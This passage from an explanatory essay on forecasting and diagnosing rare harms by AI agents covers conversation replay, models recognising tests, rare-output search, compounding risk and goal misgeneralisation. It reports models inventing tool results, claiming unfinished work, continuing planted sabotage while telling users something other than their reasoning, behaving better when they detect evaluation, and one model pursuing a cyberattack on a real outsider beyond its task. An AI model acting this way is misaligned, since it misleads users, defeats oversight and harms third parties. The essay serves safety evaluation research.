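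The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for example by inventing a web search result or claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts for 60 combinations of category and model had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the categories differ so much in frequency. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the grader found extremist content in about 5 replies per 100,000 and fabricated facts in about 320. Any forecast that puts the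 categories in roughly the right order will correlate well with the results.

Predicting changes between models is harder. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For 13 of these changes, Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Replay got 12 of the 13 right and the older test got 7.

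But replay's average score over all 20 categories was slightly worse than that of a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20, and it helped most where misbehavior rates changed more. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9.

The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in replies per 100,000.

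| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it were doing a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and had the direction wrong. But an automated audit of replayed conversations would have discovered the behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

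The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after OpenAI released the model but before looking at how it had behaved. After seeing the results, they corrected errors in both forecasts they were comparing with replay. In the corrected analysis, replay estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmed.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that worked differently. The replay environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rest came from differences between users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4.

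A realistic environment is harder to provide for an agent, because an invoice agent being replayed must not send real payments. In a separate test, the researchers replayed about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. A language model judge, shown pairs of real and simulated runs, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about chance, once the simulator had the original run, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rates of misbehaviour in these simulated runs were close to those in the real runs.

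The categories about misleading users are the most relevant to harm that nobody requested. According to the grader, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about once in 480 replies. That is a high rate for false reporting, although each case may be trivial. The figure doesn't show whether the behaviour came from human text or from rewards in post-training. Replay draws only one reply in each context, so it can't distinguish a rare lie in an ordinary conversation from a likely lie in an unusual one.

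Replaying old conversations can only find failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also contain no examples of what users will do with new tools or permissions.

Outside assessors who can't replay private conversations can use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but the researchers did not test whether public data would work for agents.

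### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because its context looks like a test. When asked which transcripts of its own work came from evaluations, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from each type of traditional test as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

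A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the test, so a monitor also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written while working. In two groups of alignment tests, which check for scheming and for cheating on tasks, the model stated that it was being evaluated for alignment in 1.2 and 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. More general reasoning about oversight appeared in 62 and 76 percent of the test runs and in 0.12 percent of real conversations. On all these measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

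Recognition could make an estimate far too low. Suppose the invoice agent steals once in 1,000 invoices that it takes to be real and once in 100,000 that it takes to be part of a test. If it recognises 99 percent of test invoices, the measured rate is

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00002.

If the model mistakes 5 percent of real invoices for tests, its rate of harmful actions in use is about 0.00095, or about 48 times the measured rate. Testing it on more invoices of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise, but no closer to the rate in use.

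An agent can behave this way without a hidden plan. Human clerks presumably steal less when they know an auditor is watching, and a faithful generative model of their behaviour would do the same. The problem probably also affects Jones and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, since two lettered options look very much like a test. Replay reduces the problem by removing such cues, but a developer would still have to check that the simulated tools don't introduce new ones.

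### Searching for rare contexts

When failures are too rare to turn up in replayed conversations, one can search for the contexts that cause them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular output, given an exact rule for generating random inputs, when that output is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They ran the model at temperature zero, so all the rarity came from the inputs.

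They used very small models, with one to four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. Each target was a single token that the model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

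Two of the methods applied importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs. Wu and Hilton favoured input tokens that made the target more likely, then reweighted the results.

Another method estimates the probability of a target token without needing to find an input that produces it. It records the model's internal activity just before the output for many random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are also independent.

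Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use internal activity because bad inputs can be too hard to find by search. Their extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. A well-hidden trigger for harmful behaviour could be similarly hard to find.

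RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues developed, applies the search to whole responses and needs no access to the model's internals. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let F be the target event, such as an answer at least 20,000 tokens long, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be increasingly severe events leading up to it, with Fₘ equal to F. Then

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁),

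where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among prompts that already produce F₁.

The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10 percent with the most severe responses. It makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes whose responses are at least as severe as the least severe one it kept, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It repeats the selection and changes until enough prompts reach the target severity. If that takes m − 1 rounds of selection, the estimated probability that a random prompt reaches the target is 0.1^(m−1) times the share of the final set that does.

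With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs in successive rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5 percent of prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer.

The result depends heavily on how the method generates its prompts. RareTrap draws random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a separate model, so the prompts needn't resemble anything a user would write. Replacing that separate model with another changed one Nvidia model's probability of an overlong answer from about one in two to about one in 100. Eshra and colleagues warn readers to treat their results as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". With the same prompt generator,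 ten open models had probabilities ranging from 0.0013 to 1. This kind of test could help a developer compare versions of an agent.

The researchers tested RareTrap only on overlong and repetitive answers, which have natural degrees of severity. A diverted payment has no such degrees, but a developer with access to the model's probabilities could use the probability of the private account number as the severity score. The developer would also need a way to generate realistic invoices. RareTrap agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared them, but they make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

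### What each method would find

The methods would give very different results for different invoice agents. In the table, one agent has the same small probability of harm on every invoice, and another follows the straight line from the worked example across all its invoices. A third always steals on one invoice in 10 million and never on the rest. The developer can read the model's probabilities for the extrapolation. The developer also replays each invoice once at temperature 1, while the search looks for thefts at temperature zero.

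| Agent | Extrapolation from 1,000 invoices | Replay of a million invoices | Search at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft in 100,000 on every invoice | Forecasts one in 100,000 for every invoice | About ten thefts | No thefts, because theft is never the likeliest action |
| Harm probability that rises along the line | Forecasts about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 100,000 | Probably no thefts | Almost certainly no thefts |
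| Certain theft on one invoice in 10 million | Almost certainly no warning | A 10 percent chance of a theft | A theft, if the search reaches that invoice |

A clean result from any one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. A developer could learn more by replaying real invoices and measuring the probability of theft on each one. Those probabilities could serve as the scores for an extrapolation, without relying on test questions. Jones and colleagues recommend taking test contexts from past use where possible.

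Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for having oversampled them. Suppose 1 percent of invoices announce new bank details, and an agent steals on one in 10 million invoices overall, but only on these. The chance of theft on each of these invoices is then one in 100,000, so replaying 100,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of producing a theft, compared with 1 percent for 100,000 randomly chosen invoices. When estimating the overall rate, the developer would count each theft found this way as one-hundredth of a theft found by random sampling. The developer would still have to replay a sample of the other invoices, in case the agent also steals on those.

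Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, by tracking the highest harm probability in live use and updating the line as new contexts arrive, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. The developer would then depend less on next year's invoices resembling last year's, but an invoice on which theft is certain could still arrive without warning.

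## Adding up the risk over long tasks and many copies

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm on each task, a company that gives it a million tasks should expect one harm. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The expected number of harms is one however the tasks are related, but the 63 percent chance of at least one holds only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the company runs the tasks in batches of 1,000, and whatever causes harm in one task causes it in every task in the batch. The chance of any harm then falls to about one in 1,000, but if it happens there will be 1,000 harms.

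### Independent slips and a persistent persona

Suppose two agents that process invoices each take 1,000 steps per rollout. The first has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action at every step. The second adopts the persona of a dishonest clerk at the start of one rollout in 1,000 and keeps it to the end. Both produce about one harmful rollout in 1,000, so counting harmful rollouts can't distinguish them.

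The two agents' rates of harm differ once the tasks get longer. With 10,000 steps per rollout, the first agent causes harm in about one rollout in 100, while the second agent's rate stays at one in 1,000.

The two agents differ far more on harms that take several steps. Setting up a fictitious supplier, approving its invoices and adjusting the ledger to match might take 20 deliberate actions. The chance that the first agent slips at 20 particular steps is (10⁻⁶)²⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰. Even if any 20 of the 1,000 steps would do, the chance is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹. The second agent only needs to draw its dishonest persona once. If that persona carries out each of the 20 steps with probability 0.95, the agent completes the fraud in about one rollout in 2,800.

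Real agents could fall anywhere between these two. Suppose harm starts at any step with probability 10⁻⁶, as in the first agent, but each harmful step is followed by another with probability c. The chance of 20 harmful steps in a row is then about 0.001 × c¹⁹ per rollout.

| Chance that another harmful step follows (c) | Chance of the 20-step fraud per rollout |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | One in 520 million |
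| 0.9 | One in 7,400 |
| 0.99 | One in 1,200 |

For serious harms, a developer therefore needs to know both c and the rate at which harm starts. An agent that diverts one payment and then immediately returns to honest work may even report the error.

### Harms that need several copies

Some harms need more than one agent. Suppose one copy registers suppliers, another approves invoices and a third sends payments, so a large theft requires all three to be dishonest. If each copy independently draws a dishonest persona with probability 0.001, all three do so about once in a billion rollouts. If the copies instead make independent slips, each must slip at the step the theft requires, and the chance of all three doing so is about 10⁻¹⁸.

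Copies that share context are not independent. Suppose all three read the same notes, and once in 10,000 rollouts the notes contain something that makes each copy dishonest with probability 0.9. This raises each copy's own rate of dishonesty by less than a tenth, which a developer who tested the copies one at a time would hardly notice. But the chance that all three are dishonest rises to about 0.0001 × 0.9³, or 7 in 100,000, which is roughly 73,000 times as high as before.

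If a company runs 1,000 independent copies at once, there is about an 8 percent chance that at least three are dishonest. To act together, those copies would still have to hold the right jobs and find each other.

Some evidence suggests that models affect one another in this way. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) followed 12 traits of four models through more than 3,500 games and found that the traits got worse as the models interacted. Repeating the system prompt made them worsen more. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), new instances that inherited a misaligned memory usually attempted the harmful action when they could, though the researchers had made some of the models misaligned beforehand.

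### How imitation errors compound

Researchers studied the same problem in imitation learning well before language models became agents. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a learner's errors can compound because its actions determine which situations it meets next. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose that, in situations the expert gets into, the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the expert's situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, and at worst it errs at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

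ε · T + ε · (T − 1) + … + ε · 1 = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

The usual form of the bound is T²ε, which is looser because it lets the mistakes be concentrated in the early steps.

With ε at one in a million and T at 1,000, the sum is an average of about 0.5 mistakes per rollout. A learner that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.001. About one rollout in 1,000 goes wrong in both cases, but compounding raises the number of mistakes in each failed rollout from one to about 500, much like the difference between the two invoice agents.

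The result doesn't transfer directly to a model of human text. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the result's assumptions, which include a deterministic expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Some clerks steal and others don't, so a model that steals as often as they do makes no mistake by this measure. The theorem's worst case also comes from a learner that has no examples of what to do after an error, but human text has plenty of examples of what people do after they have done something wrong. Some confess and some carry on, so what the model does next depends on which of these its context makes more likely.

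Post-training may also help. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes of interaction, so that the learner is trained on situations its own actions led to. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own rollouts does something similar, but only for mistakes common enough to appear in training.

### Mistakes in a model's own history

Researchers can test whether an early error makes later ones more likely by changing the history that a model reads. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly, but even the best of the first group tested, with 32 billion parameters, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without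 an error.

If errors were independent and uncorrected, a model that got each step right with probability p could take about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no errors fell to s. With an error rate of one in a million per step, that chance would fall to 50% after about 693,000 steps. But the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so this formula would have overestimated how many steps they could take without an error.

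To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history well but still got worse when it contained errors, probably because a model trained to continue text continues a record full of errors with more errors.

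However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. Another possible reason is that their context left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked through each turn afresh. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

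Recovering from an error may be harder in conversation than in arithmetic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

However, a model that corrects its arithmetic could still carry on with a fraud, because the fraud may be consistent with the context.

### Misdeeds in a model's own history

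In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four Claude models as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. If each scenario ran once per model, this shows only that a model's average sabotage rate was probably below about 1 percent. Results vary much more in tests where the history already contains misdeeds.

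The institute then had another model write the beginnings of sabotage attempts and presented these to the four models as their own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, and Opus 4.6 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, what it told the user differed from its private reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

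A rate of 7 percent could imply very different risks of a long fraud. If the model had a fresh 7 percent chance of continuing at each step, completing 19 further steps would be practically impossible. If it always continued in 7 percent of contexts and never in the rest, 7 percent of the frauds that started would run to completion. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

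Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models short stories in which the model had already taken three harmful actions, and asked each to choose between two safe next steps and two harmful ones. With neutral instructions, several leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose harm in 100 stories, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose it in 76. When the instructions also required consistency with the earlier behaviour, the leading models that had never chosen harm chose it at least 91 percent of the time. With the same requirement but a harmless history, no model chose harm more than 8 percent of the time.

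The harmful history therefore clearly mattered when combined with that instruction. Its effect under neutral instructions is uncertain because Rodríguez Salgado didn't test a harmless history with them. The histories were also hand-written summaries, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

Models may react differently to a history they produced themselves than to one written for them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed models transcripts of misaligned behaviour presented as their own, then asked whether they had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of them. The study did not compare these with misaligned transcripts the model had written, so some of the denials may have been a reaction to the content. But a model that abandons sabotage begun by someone else might continue sabotage it began itself,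 in which case the low rates in the British tests would understate the risk.

The strongest evidence of persistence comes from a real incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. The project was run by a real person unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task in simulation from a summary of the model's work, just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

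When asked directly and given the same heavily edited summary, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. This doesn't look much like a dishonest persona that takes over everything the model writes. The course of action persisted, often supported by poor reasons for believing the target was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often as the task went on, although the evidence for it hadn't improved.

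Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 got as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate for the seven other models ranged from zero to 32 percent. The researchers divide such an attack into five stages. If the stages were independent, Mythos 5 would have needed a probability of about 0.9 at each stage to reach that 60 percent rate, which is too high for its actions to be considered slips.

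These attacks therefore belong to the context tail, since harm was likely once the model was stuck on a hard task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the attacks came from training that favoured completing tasks, though they had little information about how the models were trained. If so, the attacks may not come from imitating dishonest people. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but some of them also recognised the scenarios as alignment tests much more often, so it is unclear how much they really improved.

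The developer of the invoice agent could measure persistence more directly. When the agent enters an account number, the developer could force the rare digit that begins a private account, then let the agent continue in a sandbox. Everything else in the history would be the agent's own work. Repeating this many times would show how often the agent finishes the theft, how often it reports the payment, and what it does over the next 20 steps.

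### Whether characters turn bad more easily than they turn back

The 2023 forum post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, makes the well-known conjecture that persistence works in only one direction. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* separates this from two other claims in the post. One is that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out, because a model with a detailed idea of a character needs little more to specify its opposite, and because stories that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it. The other is that reinforcement learning from human feedback won't remove a bad character that pretends to be good, because evaluators reward the answers it gives.

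The third claim, which the post calls a conjecture, is that a simulated good character will eventually turn bad and stay bad. One bad act rules out a good character, who has no reason to behave badly, but no amount of polite behaviour rules out a bad character pretending to be good. As evidence, the post cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not become friendly again.

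The asymmetry doesn't make the turn inevitable. Suppose a good character always acts well, a bad one acts well half the time, and a model starts by giving each a probability of one half. Each good act doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after ten good acts the odds are 1,024 to one. The chance that a bad act ever occurs is one half, the same as the chance that the character was bad from the start. More generally, if the model updates correctly on its whole history, the probability it gives to the bad character stays the same on average over many rollouts. For an invoice agent that starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of being a dishonest clerk, that chance still averages one in 1,000 after 10,000 steps.

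The conjecture is more plausible if the model can see only its most recent acts. If it sees the last ten, its probability for the bad character never falls below one in 1,025, so a bad act will eventually occur. If the bad character then stops pretending to be good, the ten visible acts will soon all be bad and the model can't return to the good character. This could matter for agents on long tasks, because the software around them often replaces older context with a summary. A summary that recorded one theft and left out 5,000 honest payments would have the same effect, though mentioning the payments could preserve most of the evidence in a few words.

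The Bing conversations are weak evidence because people mostly share the strange ones. Later experiments with post-trained models mostly suggest the opposite. In UK AISI's scenarios, no model turned to sabotage after honest work, and models actively continued sabotage in at most 7 percent of the histories that began with it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted reasoning that favoured the opposite of a model's usual preference, such as blockbuster games instead of indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual answer about half the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. These preferences were harmless, but the results show that a model can return to its usual character after departing from it.

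The evidence is somewhat better for the claim that training for a property makes its opposite easier to bring out, because narrow training can make an assistant broadly misaligned. But a little harmless training was also enough to reverse that change in ordinary tests. Mythos 5's persistence is the best evidence for the conjecture, although the model was continuing an attack it had already planned, which is different from a good character gradually breaking down. None of these experiments tested base models, to which the original argument applies most directly.

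## Telling a rare sampled harm from a misgeneralised goal

After an agent does harm, the change its operator should make depends on the cause. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only confused, and perhaps trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter.

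If an invoice agent pays a private account, it may have sampled a one-in-1,000 action that it won't repeat for a long time, or it may have a misgeneralised goal that it will pursue on every suitable invoice. A single theft looks the same in the ledger either way, so the operator has to experiment to find out which it was.

### A wrong goal in a simple game

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they tested it on levels with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.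 Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. Training therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer getting the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues say that a goal has misgeneralised when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different one. If the agent dies or gets stuck, that is a capability failure.

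To make "appears to pursue" exact, they compare two explanations of τ, the record of a run. One treats the agent as choosing actions to maximise some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule with no aim. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

meaning that the explanation with an aim makes the observed behaviour more probable.

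An agent's success rate alone can hide the fact that it learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent reached the end and jumped up and down forever, with the coin to its left.

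More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when only 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to collect coins anywhere when they were spread over the rightmost fifth of the training levels.

The word "goal" may suggest too much here. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent never weighed the coin against the wall.

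To show the same thing in a language model, a researcher would need to identify two aims that fit the training data equally well, build contexts in which they lead to different actions, and find that the model competently pursues the unintended one. This is harder than in a game because nobody can list all the aims that fit a language model's training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) repeats a speculative example about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. It competently answered questions its developers hadn't meant it to, such as how to commit crimes. Perhaps it had learned to be informative, when its developers wanted it to be helpful and harmless.

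The invoice agent would behave much like the agent in the coin game if it reliably paid forged invoices with a known supplier's name and rejected genuine invoices from new suppliers.

### What each explanation predicts

Five tests help distinguish a rare sampled harm from one caused by a misgeneralised goal. The table also includes reward-seeking, in which an agent does what earned reward in training or what it expects a grader to reward.

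| Test | Rare sample | Misgeneralised goal | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from just before the act | The harm almost never recurs | The harm usually recurs | The harm usually recurs |
| Lower the temperature | The harm becomes much rarer | The harm stays common | The harm stays common |
| Change the context but keep the opportunity | The rate stays low | The harm occurs wherever it serves the wrong aim | The harm occurs wherever it should raise the score |
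| Compare with the base model | The base model's rate is similar or higher | The base model's rate is usually lower | The base model's rate is lower |
| Compare separate harms | They have little in common | They serve one aim | They serve the score on the task at hand |

Before running any of them, the operator should check that the agent understood what it was doing. *Model Incrimination* describes six simulated environments for practising such investigations. The investigations begin with a list of possible causes, because a worrying act can come from confusion.

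### Rerunning from just before the act

The operator restores everything that was in the agent's context just before it entered the private account number, then lets it continue in a sandbox. Suppose the agent steals in 7 of 10 reruns. If its chance of stealing there were one in 1,000, seven or more thefts would occur in only about one in 10¹⁹ sets of ten reruns, so theft can't be a rare output in that context. If the agent instead steals in none of 1,000 reruns, its chance of stealing there is probably below 0.3 percent. The original theft shouldn't count towards either total, because the operator chose this context knowing it had led to a theft.

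Ten reruns on the same invoice are often enough to tell a rare sample from a misgeneralised goal. Suppose that a million invoices include 1,000 on which a misgeneralised goal makes the agent steal with probability 0.7, and that it steals with probability 0.001 on the rest. It would commit about 700 thefts on the first group and 1,000 on the others, so before any reruns, the odds that a given theft was a rare sample are about 10 to 7. One harmful rerun multiplies the odds of a misgeneralised goal by 700. If all ten reruns are harmless, a rare sample is about 240,000 times as likely as a misgeneralised goal. Doing 1,000 reruns instead of ten would only help to estimate how small the rate is.

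Rerunning an agent from different points in its task can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the agent steals in 7 of 10 reruns from step 400 but in none of 1,000 from step 300. Between those steps, it must have sampled something that made theft likely, such as a note to itself that nobody checks this supplier. The harm therefore began with a rare sample, although theft was likely by step 400, and a persistent persona may have kept the agent on course to steal. An operator who reran the agent only from step 400 would wrongly rule out a rare sample as the cause.

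Zero thefts in 1,000 reruns can also mislead if the sandbox differs from the original situation. The clock may show a different date, a tool may return a different result, or the agent may recognise that it is in a test.

### Temperature, context and the base model

Lowering the temperature makes a rare theft rarer but a likely one more common. If the harmful token has a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 and only one other token is possible, its probability rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at temperature 2.

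This test can fail when an agent has many ways to do the same harm. Suppose an agent pays the supplier with probability 0.4 and each of 100 private accounts with probability 0.006, so it steals 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the chance of theft drops to about 2 percent, and at zero the agent always pays the supplier, because the supplier is more likely to be paid than any single private account. An operator who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that theft had been a rare output.

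The operator can learn more about why the agent made the payment by changing the context one thing at a time. The opportunity must stay the same, so the agent keeps its payment tool and nobody checks the account number. If the agent pays anything with a known name on it, replacing the name with an unknown one will stop the payment, and removing the emails about lax bookkeeping will make no difference. If the emails made theft a likely continuation, removing them will stop the payment, and replacing the name will make no difference.

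The operator can identify the goal itself only in a context where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour.

Anthropic has automated part of this work in a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for edits to the prompt that change the model's behaviour. The researchers also asked other models to judge whether an edit would have the claimed effect. Models given tools for reading the target model's internal activity did no better than a model that saw only the transcript. For now, making the edit and rerunning the agent seems more reliable than predicting what would happen. But a behaviour with a probability of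 one in 1,000 has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in 30 responses.

Comparing the finished agent with its base model tests whether the harm could come from human text. If the base model steals once in 1,000 invoices and the finished agent once in 100,000, the agent's thefts are probably left over from what the base model learned. If the agent instead steals on 70 percent of the same invoices, post-training created or greatly strengthened the behaviour. A strengthened behaviour can still come from human text, because emergent misalignment seems to work partly by making an existing persona more likely. Outside investigators usually can't run this test because they don't have the base model.

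### Whether separate harms serve one aim

A model that accurately imitates clerks would sometimes steal, pad expenses or hide a colleague's mistake, in roughly the same proportions as clerks do. An agent with a misgeneralised goal would commit the harms that advance that goal and pass up the others. The operator should therefore also look at the chances for harm that the agent passed up.

An aim invented after the fact can easily explain a handful of harms. Three thefts can look like greed even if each was sampled independently from a population that includes thieves. A better test is to name the aim first, use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations, and check those predictions. Langosco and colleagues considered that their coin agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments favoured "go right".

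Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistently a model fails. They run the model many times on the same task and split its average error into bias, which is the error of its average behaviour, and variance, which is how much individual runs differ from that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error due to variance.

In the case of the invoice agent, score each rerun 1 for a theft and 0 for an honest payment. If the agent steals with probability p, its average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

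p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p,

or 0.3 for an agent that steals in 7 of 10 reruns and 0.999 for one that steals once in 1,000.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their failures varied from run to run. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

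Most of these failures were wrong answers and broken code, and about 30 samples per question would rarely include a one-in-1,000 harm. High variance also doesn't show that a failure is rare, since a model that picks at random among four wrong answers is always wrong. The results still count against assuming that an agent has a hidden aim just because it failed on a long task.

### Results that fit more than one explanation

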